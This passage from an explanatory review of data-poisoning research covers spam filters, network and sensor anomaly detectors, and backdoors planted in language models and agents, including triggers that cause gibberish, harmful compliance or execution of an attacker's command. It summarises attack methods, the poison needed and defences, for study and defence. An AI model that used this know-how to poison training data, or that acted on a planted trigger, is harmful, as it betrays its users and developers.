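| Original training messages | 500,000 | 2,000 or 10,000 |
| Copies of each new message | 1 to 100, chosen by results on test mail | 1 |
| Threshold | Set to block 10% of legitimate mail when comparing filters | Fixed at 0.15 and 0.9 |
| Main result reported | Spam blocked | Legitimate mail misclassified |

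Neither team ran the other's attack, so any explanation is an inference from these differences. The number of words is probably the most important. The spammer's list covered only about 0.3% of the Hotmail filters' features. When those words stopped counting as evidence of legitimate mail, a typical legitimate message still contained plenty of others that did, whereas a dictionary attack leaves very few.

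An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of words matters as well as the number. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study by Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so it blocked more legitimate mail. Common words occur in almost everybody's legitimate mail, so even a modest list of them can affect a lot of it. Lowd and Meek found their 1,000 words by searching for ones that a particular filter rated as good, and many of those may have been less common.

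Tuning the number of duplicates probably also helped the Hotmail filters, because Lowd and Meek would have chosen fewer copies if many had damaged the filter. This is a little like applying Reject On Negative Impact to a whole batch, except that the lowest setting was one copy, so they could reduce the weight of a bad batch but never reject it. The SpamBayes operator, by contrast, added whatever had arrived.

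Thresholds affect whether the damage falls on legitimate mail or on spam. If the threshold stays fixed while every message's score rises, the filter blocks more legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues instead trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to set new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate messages as spam, and it marked only a moderate number as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker had sent only 1% of the messages. A better threshold can't make up for word scores that no longer separate spam from legitimate mail, so fixed thresholds are at most a small part of the explanation.

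Barreno reports that the size of the training set had "minimal impact" on the SpamBayes results when the attacker's share stayed the same, although he compared only 2,000 and 10,000 messages, far fewer than Hotmail's 500,000. The Hotmail filters did not necessarily benefit from a smaller attacker's share, because duplication could raise the new messages from about 1% of the training data to half.

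Correct labels alone don't make retraining safe. The Hotmail result therefore seems to depend on the attacker adding a limited set of words to get spam delivered, and on the operator checking the retrained filter against ordinary mail.

### Flooding the counts and lying about the labels

An attacker can also make a filter more lenient, which is more useful to a spammer who wants to sell something. Graham-Cumming tested a way to do this without using innocent words. Suppose "cheap" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages, or 20%. If the spammer sends another 1,000 messages without that word, it appears in only 10% of spam and becomes weaker evidence. The same happens to every other typical spam word that the new messages leave out.

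He gave each of these messages a header copied from real spam and a body of one random eight-letter string, such as "HLAHEJGE". The header made the filter classify each message as spam. Because he had set the filter to train on its own classifications, it then added the message to its spam counts. He measured the effect on 10,075 of his own messages, of which 3,417 were spam. Without the attack, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam. With 100 one-word messages for every real spam message, or 341,700 in total, it caught just under 97%.

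The attacker therefore had to send 341,700 messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered, more than 3,000 for each. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that the attack worked but was impractical, and that an operator could defeat it by deleting rare words from the database or not training on every message.

The number of messages a spammer must send depends partly on how the filter counts words. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignore repeats within a message, while POPFile, which Graham-Cumming wrote, counts every occurrence. Graham-Cumming notes that a spammer attacking a filter that divides by the total number of words, as POPFile does, could put many random words in each message and would need fewer messages.

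Attackers can falsify labels much more easily when users supply them. Gmail's users can mark messages in their spam folder as "not spam", and spammers can open accounts too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result, so his account is good evidence that spammers attempt poisoning on a large scale, but not that they succeed.

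These reports reverse the label on which the Hotmail recovery depended, and a faster retraining schedule puts the lie into effect sooner. Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, for example by capping each user's reports or giving each additional report less weight.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before launch, and look at how many verdicts have changed.
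- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal content, and launch a new classifier only if it gets them right.

He also warns against giving too much weight to the errors that users report. This conflicts with duplicating recent mail, as Lowd and Meek did. The conflict is hard to avoid, because a sudden wave of corrections may mean that the filter has started making mistakes or that somebody is attacking it.

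Attackers can also use the reporting system against legitimate content. Bursztein describes people filing false complaints to damage competitors or take revenge. He advises services to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone, so that a burst of complaints alone can't trigger a penalty.

### Poison that grows from one refit to the next

Comparing a new model with the previous one, as Bursztein suggests, works best against sudden changes. A patient attacker may be able to make every change small. Berkeley researchers called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

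A hypothetical example shows how an attacker can benefit from waiting for a detector to retrain. The detector monitors the water level in a tank and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 10 units from the average of its training data. The normal level is 50, and an attacker who controls the sensor wants to report 80. Reporting 80 immediately would set off the alarm, so the attacker reports 58 until the detector retrains. If it retrains only on the latest readings, its average moves to 58. The attacker then reports 66 until the next retraining, and 74 until the one after that. The average is now 74, so a reading of 80 is within 10 units and doesn't set off the alarm.

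In this example, training only on readings that raised no alarm would have made no difference. None of the poisoned readings raised an alarm, because the detector judged each by a standard that the earlier ones had already shifted. A longer training window would have slowed the attacker. If half of the data at the first refit had been old readings of 50, the average would have moved only to 54.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested the idea on a detector that monitors large computer networks for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. It uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. The detector learns four such patterns from the traffic on all the network's links. It then subtracts from new traffic whatever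 these patterns explain, and raises an alarm if too much is left over.

From one compromised point in the network, the attacker sends junk traffic that fluctuates strongly along the route of the planned flood. Because PCA fits its patterns to the variation in traffic, one or more of them shift towards that route at the next refit. When the flood comes, more of it fits the learned patterns of normal variation, so less is left over to trigger the alarm.

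The researchers used traffic measurements from Abilene, a research network with 12 main connection points. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. In the more effective of two one-week attacks, the attacker added the most junk when traffic was already heavy. Raising average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and raising it by 10% brought the rate to 24%. In the boiling frog version, the attacker increased traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, after which the detector had a 50% chance of missing the flood.

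Three compounded increases of 5% come to about 16%, so the slow attacker also sent more junk in total than the one who added 10%, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. But the slow attacker never had to raise traffic by more than 5% in a week, so an operator looking for sudden jumps would have had less to notice. Weekly retraining gave the attacker three chances to shift the detector's baseline for normal traffic.

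Some detectors appeared to resist gradual poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings, but only readings that raised no alarm entered the next training set.

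The simpler of their two poisoning methods works much like the tank example. It tries a reading halfway between the current poison and the final target. If the detector accepts the reading, the method adds it to the training data, retrains the detector and moves closer to the target. If the detector raises an alarm, the method tries a smaller step. The other method calculates how each change to the poison would alter the trained network.

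Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, the methods could hide four. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped three of these, and a stricter alarm threshold stopped the fourth. The researchers suggest that physical laws tie the readings together, and that a small network has too few adjustable weights to accept a false reading without also raising alarms on normal ones.

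Their own later paper, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), largely overturned this result. They recreated seven of the attacks on water-level sensors by altering recordings of normal operation, because the original recordings didn't include the true readings during an attack. The step-by-step method now hid all seven when the detector looked at two readings at a time, and six of the seven when it looked at 30. The recreated attacks weren't identical to those in the first study, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also poisoned a detector for a simulated chemical plant, where automatic controllers react to every false reading and make the attack harder to plan. All four attacks on the plant succeeded after four to 11 rounds of poison. The detector raised no alarm in three of them, and in the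 fourth it raised one only just before the plant shut down.

The 2022 experiments leave the defender some advantages. Two detectors running side by side, one using short sequences of readings and the other long ones, were much harder to poison than either one alone. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight rounds of poison against the first detector and five against the second, but 62 against both. With unlimited time, Kravchik and colleagues could make a detector accept almost any attack on such signals, but many attacks took several times as much poison as there was original training data. They point out that during such a long campaign a human operator may notice something, or normal changes in the plant may make the earlier poison useless.

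## The view that retraining works if the attacker's share or time is limited

A proof can cover every attack that meets certain conditions, whereas an experiment can rule out only the attacks that somebody thought to try, which is why Kravchik and Shabtai's reassuring result on sensor detectors lasted only two years. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the most that an attacker can achieve against a simple detector that keeps retraining on the traffic it accepts. An operator can safely retrain this detector on partly hostile data if the attacker supplies a small enough share of it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, found a similar limit for a group of classifiers that vote, where retraining is safe if the attack started recently enough.

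### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov's detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It accepts a new point that lies within a fixed distance (the radius) of the average position of its training points (the centre), and raises an alarm for any point farther away. It retrains after each accepted point by adding the point to its training data and recalculating the centre. The method is crude but fast, and several well-known intrusion detection systems have used it.

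The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that currently lies outside the radius. The attacker can't change the stored data and can only send new points. A point outside the radius has no effect, because the detector doesn't train on points it rejects. The best choice is a point at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the target. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly towards the target, as in other boiling frog attacks. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows exactly where the centre is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic could estimate it.

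They measure the attacker's progress by the *displacement*, D, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards the target. If the target starts 3 radii from the centre, it is 2 radii outside the accepted region, and the detector will accept it once D reaches 2.

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and never discards anything. Each attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre. The first is one of n + 1 points in the average, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points:

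D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i), which is at most ln(1 + i/n)

Each attack point has less effect than the one before. By the same formula, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to achieve a displacement of D. With n = 1,000, a displacement of 2 takes about 6,389 points. Nelson and Joseph had already proved in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with D, which seems to favour the defender strongly.

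But honest new data also have less and less effect. A detector that never forgets eventually stops adapting to changes in normal traffic, which is why it was being retrained. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov call the assumption of unlimited memory unrealistic in a shorter version of the work, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010).

If the detector instead keeps its training set at n points, discarding one whenever it adds one, each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before:

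D = i/n

A displacement of 2 now takes only 2,000 points. This formula is exact for a detector that discards an imaginary point at the current centre, and holds on average for one that discards points at random. The attack is even faster against a detector that drops its oldest points, because each early attack point replaces an honest one from near the original centre. About 1,160 points would be enough in this example.

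A cleverer rule for discarding points doesn't help much either. This rule drops the stored point most similar to the new one, to keep the training data varied. When Kloft and Laskov simulated it, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. It grew faster when the data had more dimensions, and with enough dimensions the rule was less secure than discarding the average.

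### A ceiling on the attacker's progress

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Now suppose that a fraction v of the new points come from the attacker and the rest are honest. An attack point still pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. The honest points are scattered around the original centre, so on average each one pulls the centre back by D/n. This pull is weak at first but gets stronger as the centre moves away. The expected change from one new point is therefore:

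[v − (1 − v)D] / n

This is zero when D = v/(1 − v). The expected displacement approaches that value but never exceeds it, even if the attack goes on forever. On average, an attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by up to about 0.053 radii, and one with 20% by up to 0.25. The average displacement cannot reach 2 radii unless the attacker's share reaches two thirds.

| Displacement needed | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, 1,000 points kept | Share needed when honest data also arrive |
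|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 221 | 200 | 17% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

The middle two columns assume that the attacker sends every new point, and that the detector starts with 1,000 clean ones.

The size of the training set, n, affects how quickly the attacker approaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. With a 5% share and 1,000 stored points, the expected displacement reaches half its ceiling after about 730 new points, including honest ones. With 10,000 stored points, it takes ten times as many. A larger training set also reduces random variation. The ceiling applies to the average outcome, so with a small training set the actual displacement could exceed it by chance.

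### Forgetting old data

The formulas also show that discarding old data makes a detector easier to poison but faster to recover. Suppose one detector has stored 100,000 points and never discards any, while another keeps only 1,000 and discards the average. An attacker who supplies all the new data needs about 22,140 points to move the first detector's centre by 0.2 radii, but only 200 to move the second's. If the attack then stops and only honest data arrive, the first detector needs another 122,140 points to halve the displacement, while the second needs about 690.

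Discarding old data removes old poison, but it also means an attacker needs less new poison to have the same effect. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large training set as a compromise. In practice, a short training window is better once an operator has found and stopped an attack, because it clears out the poison quickly. But it also gives each new attack more influence, so a longer window is better if attacks could begin at any time without anyone noticing.

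This recovery also depends on the detector accepting the honest data. The analysis assumes that all honest points lie within one radius of the original centre. If an attacker has moved the centre by 2 radii, practically none of them lie within one radius of the new centre. The detector will reject them as anomalies and train only on what the attacker sends, so it can't recover by itself, whatever its training window.

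### Returning to a safe state

The same problem weakens the ceiling of v/(1 − v), which Kloft and Laskov first derived by assuming that the detector accepts every honest point, even after its centre has moved. In reality, the detector would start to reject some honest points. Those points would no longer pull the centre back, so the attack would speed up.

Their solution is to limit false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, the operator assumes that an attack is under way and reloads a safe earlier state. In a 2010 preprint of the same paper, the operator also switches off retraining for a while. The attacker now has to keep false alarms below the limit, and the expected displacement can't exceed:

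[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

When the attacker's share is 5% and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. The proof also assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the line of attack, so that a reset gives the attacker no advantage.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and used a sample of 2,950 as normal traffic. For malicious traffic, they used 69 examples of 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make vulnerable software run an attacker's code. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

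Poisoning was easy when the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector kept 250 requests and discarded the one most similar to each new request, a rule that was supposedly harder to poison. The attacker had to send requests equal to between 2% and 35% of the stored set, or at most 88, before the detector accepted the exploit.

Kloft and Laskov then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need for each exploit if honest requests kept arriving. The critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, which they describe loosely as 5 to 20 percent. These shares are much lower than the two thirds in the worked example because the exploits looked a lot like normal traffic, lying only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. They argue that even 5% would be very expensive on a busy site. That seems reasonable, but on a quiet site 5% might be only a few requests an hour.

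Simulated attacks matched the predictions closely. For the exploit farthest from normal traffic, the predicted critical share was 15.2%; the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the closest exploit, the prediction was 5.5%; the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

A false-alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough in these tests to avoid constant resets. But the researchers measured false alarms on 500 requests known to be harmless, and an operator would need a similar set or somebody to check the alarms. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, to get a reliable estimate before training on them, which makes retraining safer but slower. A genuine change in traffic also causes false alarms. This is a more awkward problem, because a reset would then restore an outdated model when the detector most needed to adapt.

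### Limiting time instead of volume

The ceiling on displacement is useful only if the operator can limit the attacker's share. Wang and Feizi point out that this is often unrealistic. Someone who poisons web pages can always post more of them, and one person can pose as many users of an online service. However, nobody can post something last year. They therefore measure an attack by its dates:

- *Earliness* is the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection.
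- *Duration* is the time from the first poisoned item to the last.

If an attacker posts poisoned articles from March to May and the developer collects data until the end of August, the attack has an earliness of six months and a duration of three months, regardless of the number of articles. The attacker may also remove honest items from those months, for instance by blocking uploads.

Their defence, *temporal aggregation*, uses this limit. Each month, the developer trains a new model on recent data and keeps the old models. To classify an item, the developer runs, for example, the latest 24 models, counts each model's output as one vote, and picks the category with the most votes. A developer who already retrains every month doesn't have to train extra models, but has to run more of them for each prediction.

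Suppose that each model uses one month of data and the attack began at most eight months ago. The 16 oldest of the 24 models finished training before the attack, so they vote exactly as they would have without it. If 13 of them choose "politics" and three choose "travel", "politics" still wins by 13 votes to 11 even if the attacker makes all eight newer models vote for "travel".

The same reasoning proves the general result. An attack can't affect models trained before it began, and each later model has only one vote. A prediction is safe if the winner's lead among the older models is at least as large as the number of newer models. If ties go to the rival, the lead has to be one vote larger. The developer can check this for every prediction by counting votes, without knowing whether an attack has happened.

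The protection fails if the attack lasts long enough. If the attack in the example had started ten months ago, two more models might be poisoned. If both were among the 13 that chose "politics", the attacker could win by 13 to 11. After 13 months, an attacker can control a majority even if all 24 models would otherwise have agreed.

The rule for duration is similar, except that models trained after the attack ends can also be clean, depending on how much data each one uses. A three-month attack can affect only three models if each trains on one month of data, but 14 if each trains on 12 months, because the poisoned data then stay in use for almost a year after the attack ends.

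A short training window makes Kloft and Laskov's detector easier to poison but makes temporal aggregation safer, because temporal aggregation keeps the older models and lets them vote. An attacker can take over a one-month model fairly easily by flooding that month's data, but that model has only one vote. To outvote the models trained on older data, the attacker has to keep poisoning new data for months.

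### A test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested how much protection this gives on real data, using 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost. The headlines ran from February 2012 to December 2017, or about 2,700 a month, and the task was to predict which of 41 categories each one appeared in. They simulated monthly retraining and tested models on each month's headlines after training them only on earlier ones. They used the first 36 months only for training, which left 91,329 headlines for testing.

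A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly. Training on the latest 12 months reduced this slightly, to 53.15%, but the effect varied a lot between categories, so there is no single best training window even for one website. Accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, presumably because the news had changed. Accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%, since travel headlines change less and the model had more examples.

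With 24 voting models, each trained on one month of data, temporal aggregation protected a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and a sizeable share against attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months. A headline counted as protected only if the models classified it correctly and no attack within the limit could change the result. Adding more models to the vote greatly improved protection and reduced accuracy only slightly. Wang and Feizi calculated the protection from the votes, without poisoning any headlines, so it covers the worst possible attack, and a real attacker might do less damage.

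The worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that a single poisoned item can corrupt a whole model. Researchers had earlier used voting to defend against a limited number of poisoned items, rather than items from a limited range of dates. They split the training data into separate parts and trained one model on each, so one bad item could change only one vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, replaces the cautious lower bound for such groups of models with exact guarantees, but only against an attacker who changes labels.

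### Assumptions behind the guarantees

To put a ceiling on displacement, the operator has to know the attacker's share or at least limit it. Caps on how much each user can contribute, like those Bursztein recommends for Gmail, may help, but they fail if one person controls thousands of accounts. The limit must also hold at all times. Suppose an attacker sends 200 points in a row and then nothing while 3,800 honest ones arrive. The attacker's overall share is 5%, which should allow a displacement of only 0.053 radii. But if the detector keeps 1,000 points, the burst moves its centre by 0.2 radii, enough to get any of the 20 web exploits accepted before the honest data move the centre back. In large neural networks, the number of poisoned items may matter more than their share.

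Kloft and Laskov also assume that the detector starts with entirely clean data and that honest traffic stays centred on the same place. The second assumption fits poorly with retraining, because operators retrain when they expect normal traffic to change. If honest traffic drifts in the direction the attacker wants, it helps the attack instead of opposing it.

Temporal aggregation relies on the assumption that attackers can't choose the dates on their data. This was reasonable for HuffPost, where the publisher dated each headline, but it is riskier for the open web. If an attacker buys a domain on a published list of training pages, as in NIST's example, and the developer trusts the date on the list, new poison will look like old data and could reach models that are supposed to be clean. Wang and Feizi suggest that developers who collect data continuously can use the date they first saw each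 item. This should solve the problem if they save the content then and don't download it again later.

The 24 headline models weren't fully separate either. All of them used RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn headlines into lists of numbers, and Wang and Feizi trained only a small classifier on top each month. This saves a lot of computing, because RoBERTa processes each headline only once. But if somebody had poisoned RoBERTa, the fault could affect all 24 votes, and the proof wouldn't apply. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the two general conditions for this kind of voting. Any data that the models share must be known to be clean, and changing one item must not affect which model another item goes to. A developer who builds monthly classifiers on a large model trained on web text is unlikely to meet the first condition.

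With continued training, poison from one month may influence every later model, even after the attack has ended. Retraining then no longer limits how long the attack's effects last, but models trained before the attack still can't contain any of the poison.

More frequent retraining doesn't strengthen this defence unless the developer also keeps more models. If the developer trains a model every week and still lets 24 of them vote, an attacker can control a majority after 13 weeks instead of 13 months. Keeping a year's protection would take about four times as many models, each trained on about a quarter of the data.

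### Attackers who watch each update

An attacker who can see the effect of each refit may do more damage than one who prepares all the poison in advance. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the average damage that any such attacker can do in the long run. The limit applies when the model receives one new data point at each step, each point has a fixed probability of being poisoned, and the attacker sees the current model before choosing the poison.

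The idea wasn't entirely new, since Kloft and Laskov's attacker also sees the centre before every move, but Bose and colleagues' approach applies in principle to any learning method. In practice, they computed the limits only for estimating an average and for classifiers that add up weights. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image categories, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and none of their simulated attacks did more damage than the calculated limit. They also tested a model that predicts how people will rate a language model's answers, because such ratings often come from unknown users. This model was also just a set of weights on top of an existing language model, and they leave deeper networks to future work.

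Bose and colleagues say that the attacker in Wang and Feizi's work is not adaptive, because all the poisoning happens in one go. This is fair, but it doesn't seem to weaken the result on earliness. An attacker who watches every monthly release still can't change the models that came before the attack, and the proof already assumes that all later models vote the attacker's way.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reported a less encouraging result for models that learn from one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous weights. Even when all the honest data come from the same source, whether the model's error approaches the best achievable level over many refits depends on how often the attacker strikes, how much each attack can change the data, and whether the changes push in a consistent direction or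 average out to zero.

| Poisoned batches | Size of each attack | Direction | Can the defender guarantee that the error approaches the best level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Limited | Consistent | No |
| A constant fraction | Unlimited | Either | No |
| A fixed number, however many refits follow | Unlimited | Either | Yes |
| A constant fraction | Limited | Averages out | Yes |

The first row is consistent with the ceiling on displacement, even though in both cases the attacker has a constant share and pushes in one direction. Kloft and Laskov showed only that the damage stays below a certain level, not that it disappears. In their detector, an attacker with a 5% share keeps the centre about 0.053 radii from where it should be for as long as the attack lasts. This may be harmless for a detector whose targets are far away, but the model never becomes as good as it would have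 been with clean data.

When attacks are rare, Hu and Duan propose checking each update before accepting it. An unusually large change in the weights could mean that the new batch is poisoned, but it could also mean a clean batch is correcting earlier poison. Their test compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them, so the defender can tell whether one of the two latest batches is poisoned. The defender then rejects the suspicious batch and leaves the model unchanged.

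This doesn't work when poisoned batches keep arriving and all push the model in the same direction, because they look like a real change in the world. A stronger penalty on moving away from the old weights would reduce the poison's effect, but the model would also learn less from honest new data.

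## Does more clean data dilute poison in large models?

Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of v/(1 − v) exists because honest data keep pulling the detector back towards normal. Even in a spam filter, clean data have this effect only against some kinds of poison. Take the filter whose legitimate pile received 180 planted messages containing "cheap", and suppose the same messages also contain "zorvex", a made-up word that no real mail uses. The table shows what the two words weigh after the refit, depending on how much clean mail the filter has. (The filter here adds one to every count.)

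| Clean messages in each pile | Planted share of the legitimate pile | Weight of "cheap" | Weight of "zorvex" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | +0.17 | −5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | +1.68 | −5.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18% | +2.22 | −5.2 |

The word "cheap" had a weight of 2.30 before the attack. With enough clean mail, the weight returns almost to that value, because thousands of honest messages containing the word outnumber the planted ones. The attack's effect on "cheap" therefore depends on the attacker's share of the messages containing it. No amount of clean mail helps with "zorvex", because the planted messages remain the only evidence about it, so the effect depends on how many were planted. A spammer can add "zorvex" to any later message and lower its score by about five.

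Like "zorvex", a backdoor trigger in a language model almost never appears in ordinary text. But each training step in a neural network adjusts weights shared across all words, rather than a separate count for each word. Training on billions of clean tokens might therefore erase what the model learned from a few poisoned documents, even if the trigger never appears in the clean text.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

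Researchers used to describe these attacks by the poison's share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish still worked when the attacker controlled 0.001% of the training tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the earlier study trained models of every size on the same amount of text. A given share therefore always meant the same amount of poison, so the results couldn't show whether the share or the amount mattered.

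Souly and colleagues separated them by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They followed a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

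Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They then compared the continuations' *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

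The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Doubling the larger corpus with clean data would halve the poisoned share to 0.00008% without removing any of the 250 documents.

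Larger models also learn more from each example, so their size might have offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text. But the attack worked about equally well in the runs with half and double the data, where the clean text varied fourfold and the model stayed the same. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of data sizes by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to do so more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

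They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. According to a formula they fitted to those results, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. Other formulas might fit as well, but adding clean data clearly diluted the poison very little in this range.

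### Clean data before the poison

In continued training, most of the clean data come before the poison. Souly and colleagues tested this order on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. They took the versions that had seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text, or roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. They then trained each on up to ten batches containing only poisoned examples, in which English text turns into German after a three-word trigger.

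After about four batches, all three versions had learned the backdoor well. The last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first but was no better protected. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred documents would be enough in this setting. But it suggests that an operator who continues training an old model can't rely on the model's long clean history to protect it.

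The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made more difference. Souly and colleagues kept it at the same low value for all three versions. With the original rates, which were higher earlier in training, the number of batches was roughly the same but the results were noisier. In fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An operator could therefore make poisoning harder by lowering the learning rate, but the model would adapt more slowly, as it does with Hu and Duan's penalty on large updates.

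### Clean data after the poison

Later clean text can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues trained the latest Pythia version on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the rest of its original schedule, just under 1,000 batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. If such a rate falls ten points between batches 10 and 100, it takes until batch 1,000 to fall another ten, and until batch 10,000 to fall ten more. At the end of the schedule, the backdoor was weaker but still present.

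The researchers ran a longer test from the halfway version. They planted the backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, continuing with each until the backdoor worked almost every time, and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 batches. The backdoor faded in all three cases, but at different rates. In one case it faded faster than in another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three curves, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

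Training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. These mistakes soon became rare, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester who doesn't know the exact trigger would therefore see fewer signs of the backdoor.

The clean training in these tests was short. Even 1,700 batches are only about 1% of Pythia's full training run, so a large refit might remove much more of the poison's effect. When Llama was fine-tuned on the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell close to zero.

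Models also forget other things they have seen only a few times. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. In one, they scattered the answers to test questions through the training text. Answers that appeared four times improved the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for answers that appeared 144 times. By the end of training, the model had forgotten much of what it learned from the rarer answers. An attacker who can keep posting the same poison could counteract this forgetting.

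### Backdoors that take more than 250 documents

Other researchers have confirmed that pretraining can plant backdoors, but the figure of 250 documents has less independent support. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted two previously studied backdoors in the same training run, one that produces gibberish and one that makes the model repeat its prompt. The model leaked far more of its prompts when the trigger was present. They used 235 million poisoned tokens, about 0.1% of the training data and some 560 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. They did not test for the smallest effective dose.

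The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. Producing gibberish and switching languages are both simple, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a model to add a hidden action to its normal work. They also concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

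Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried something harder still. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models that they later turned into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger and a model of 4 billion parameters, the results were:

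| Share of the 100 billion pretraining tokens | Successful prompts after all later training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

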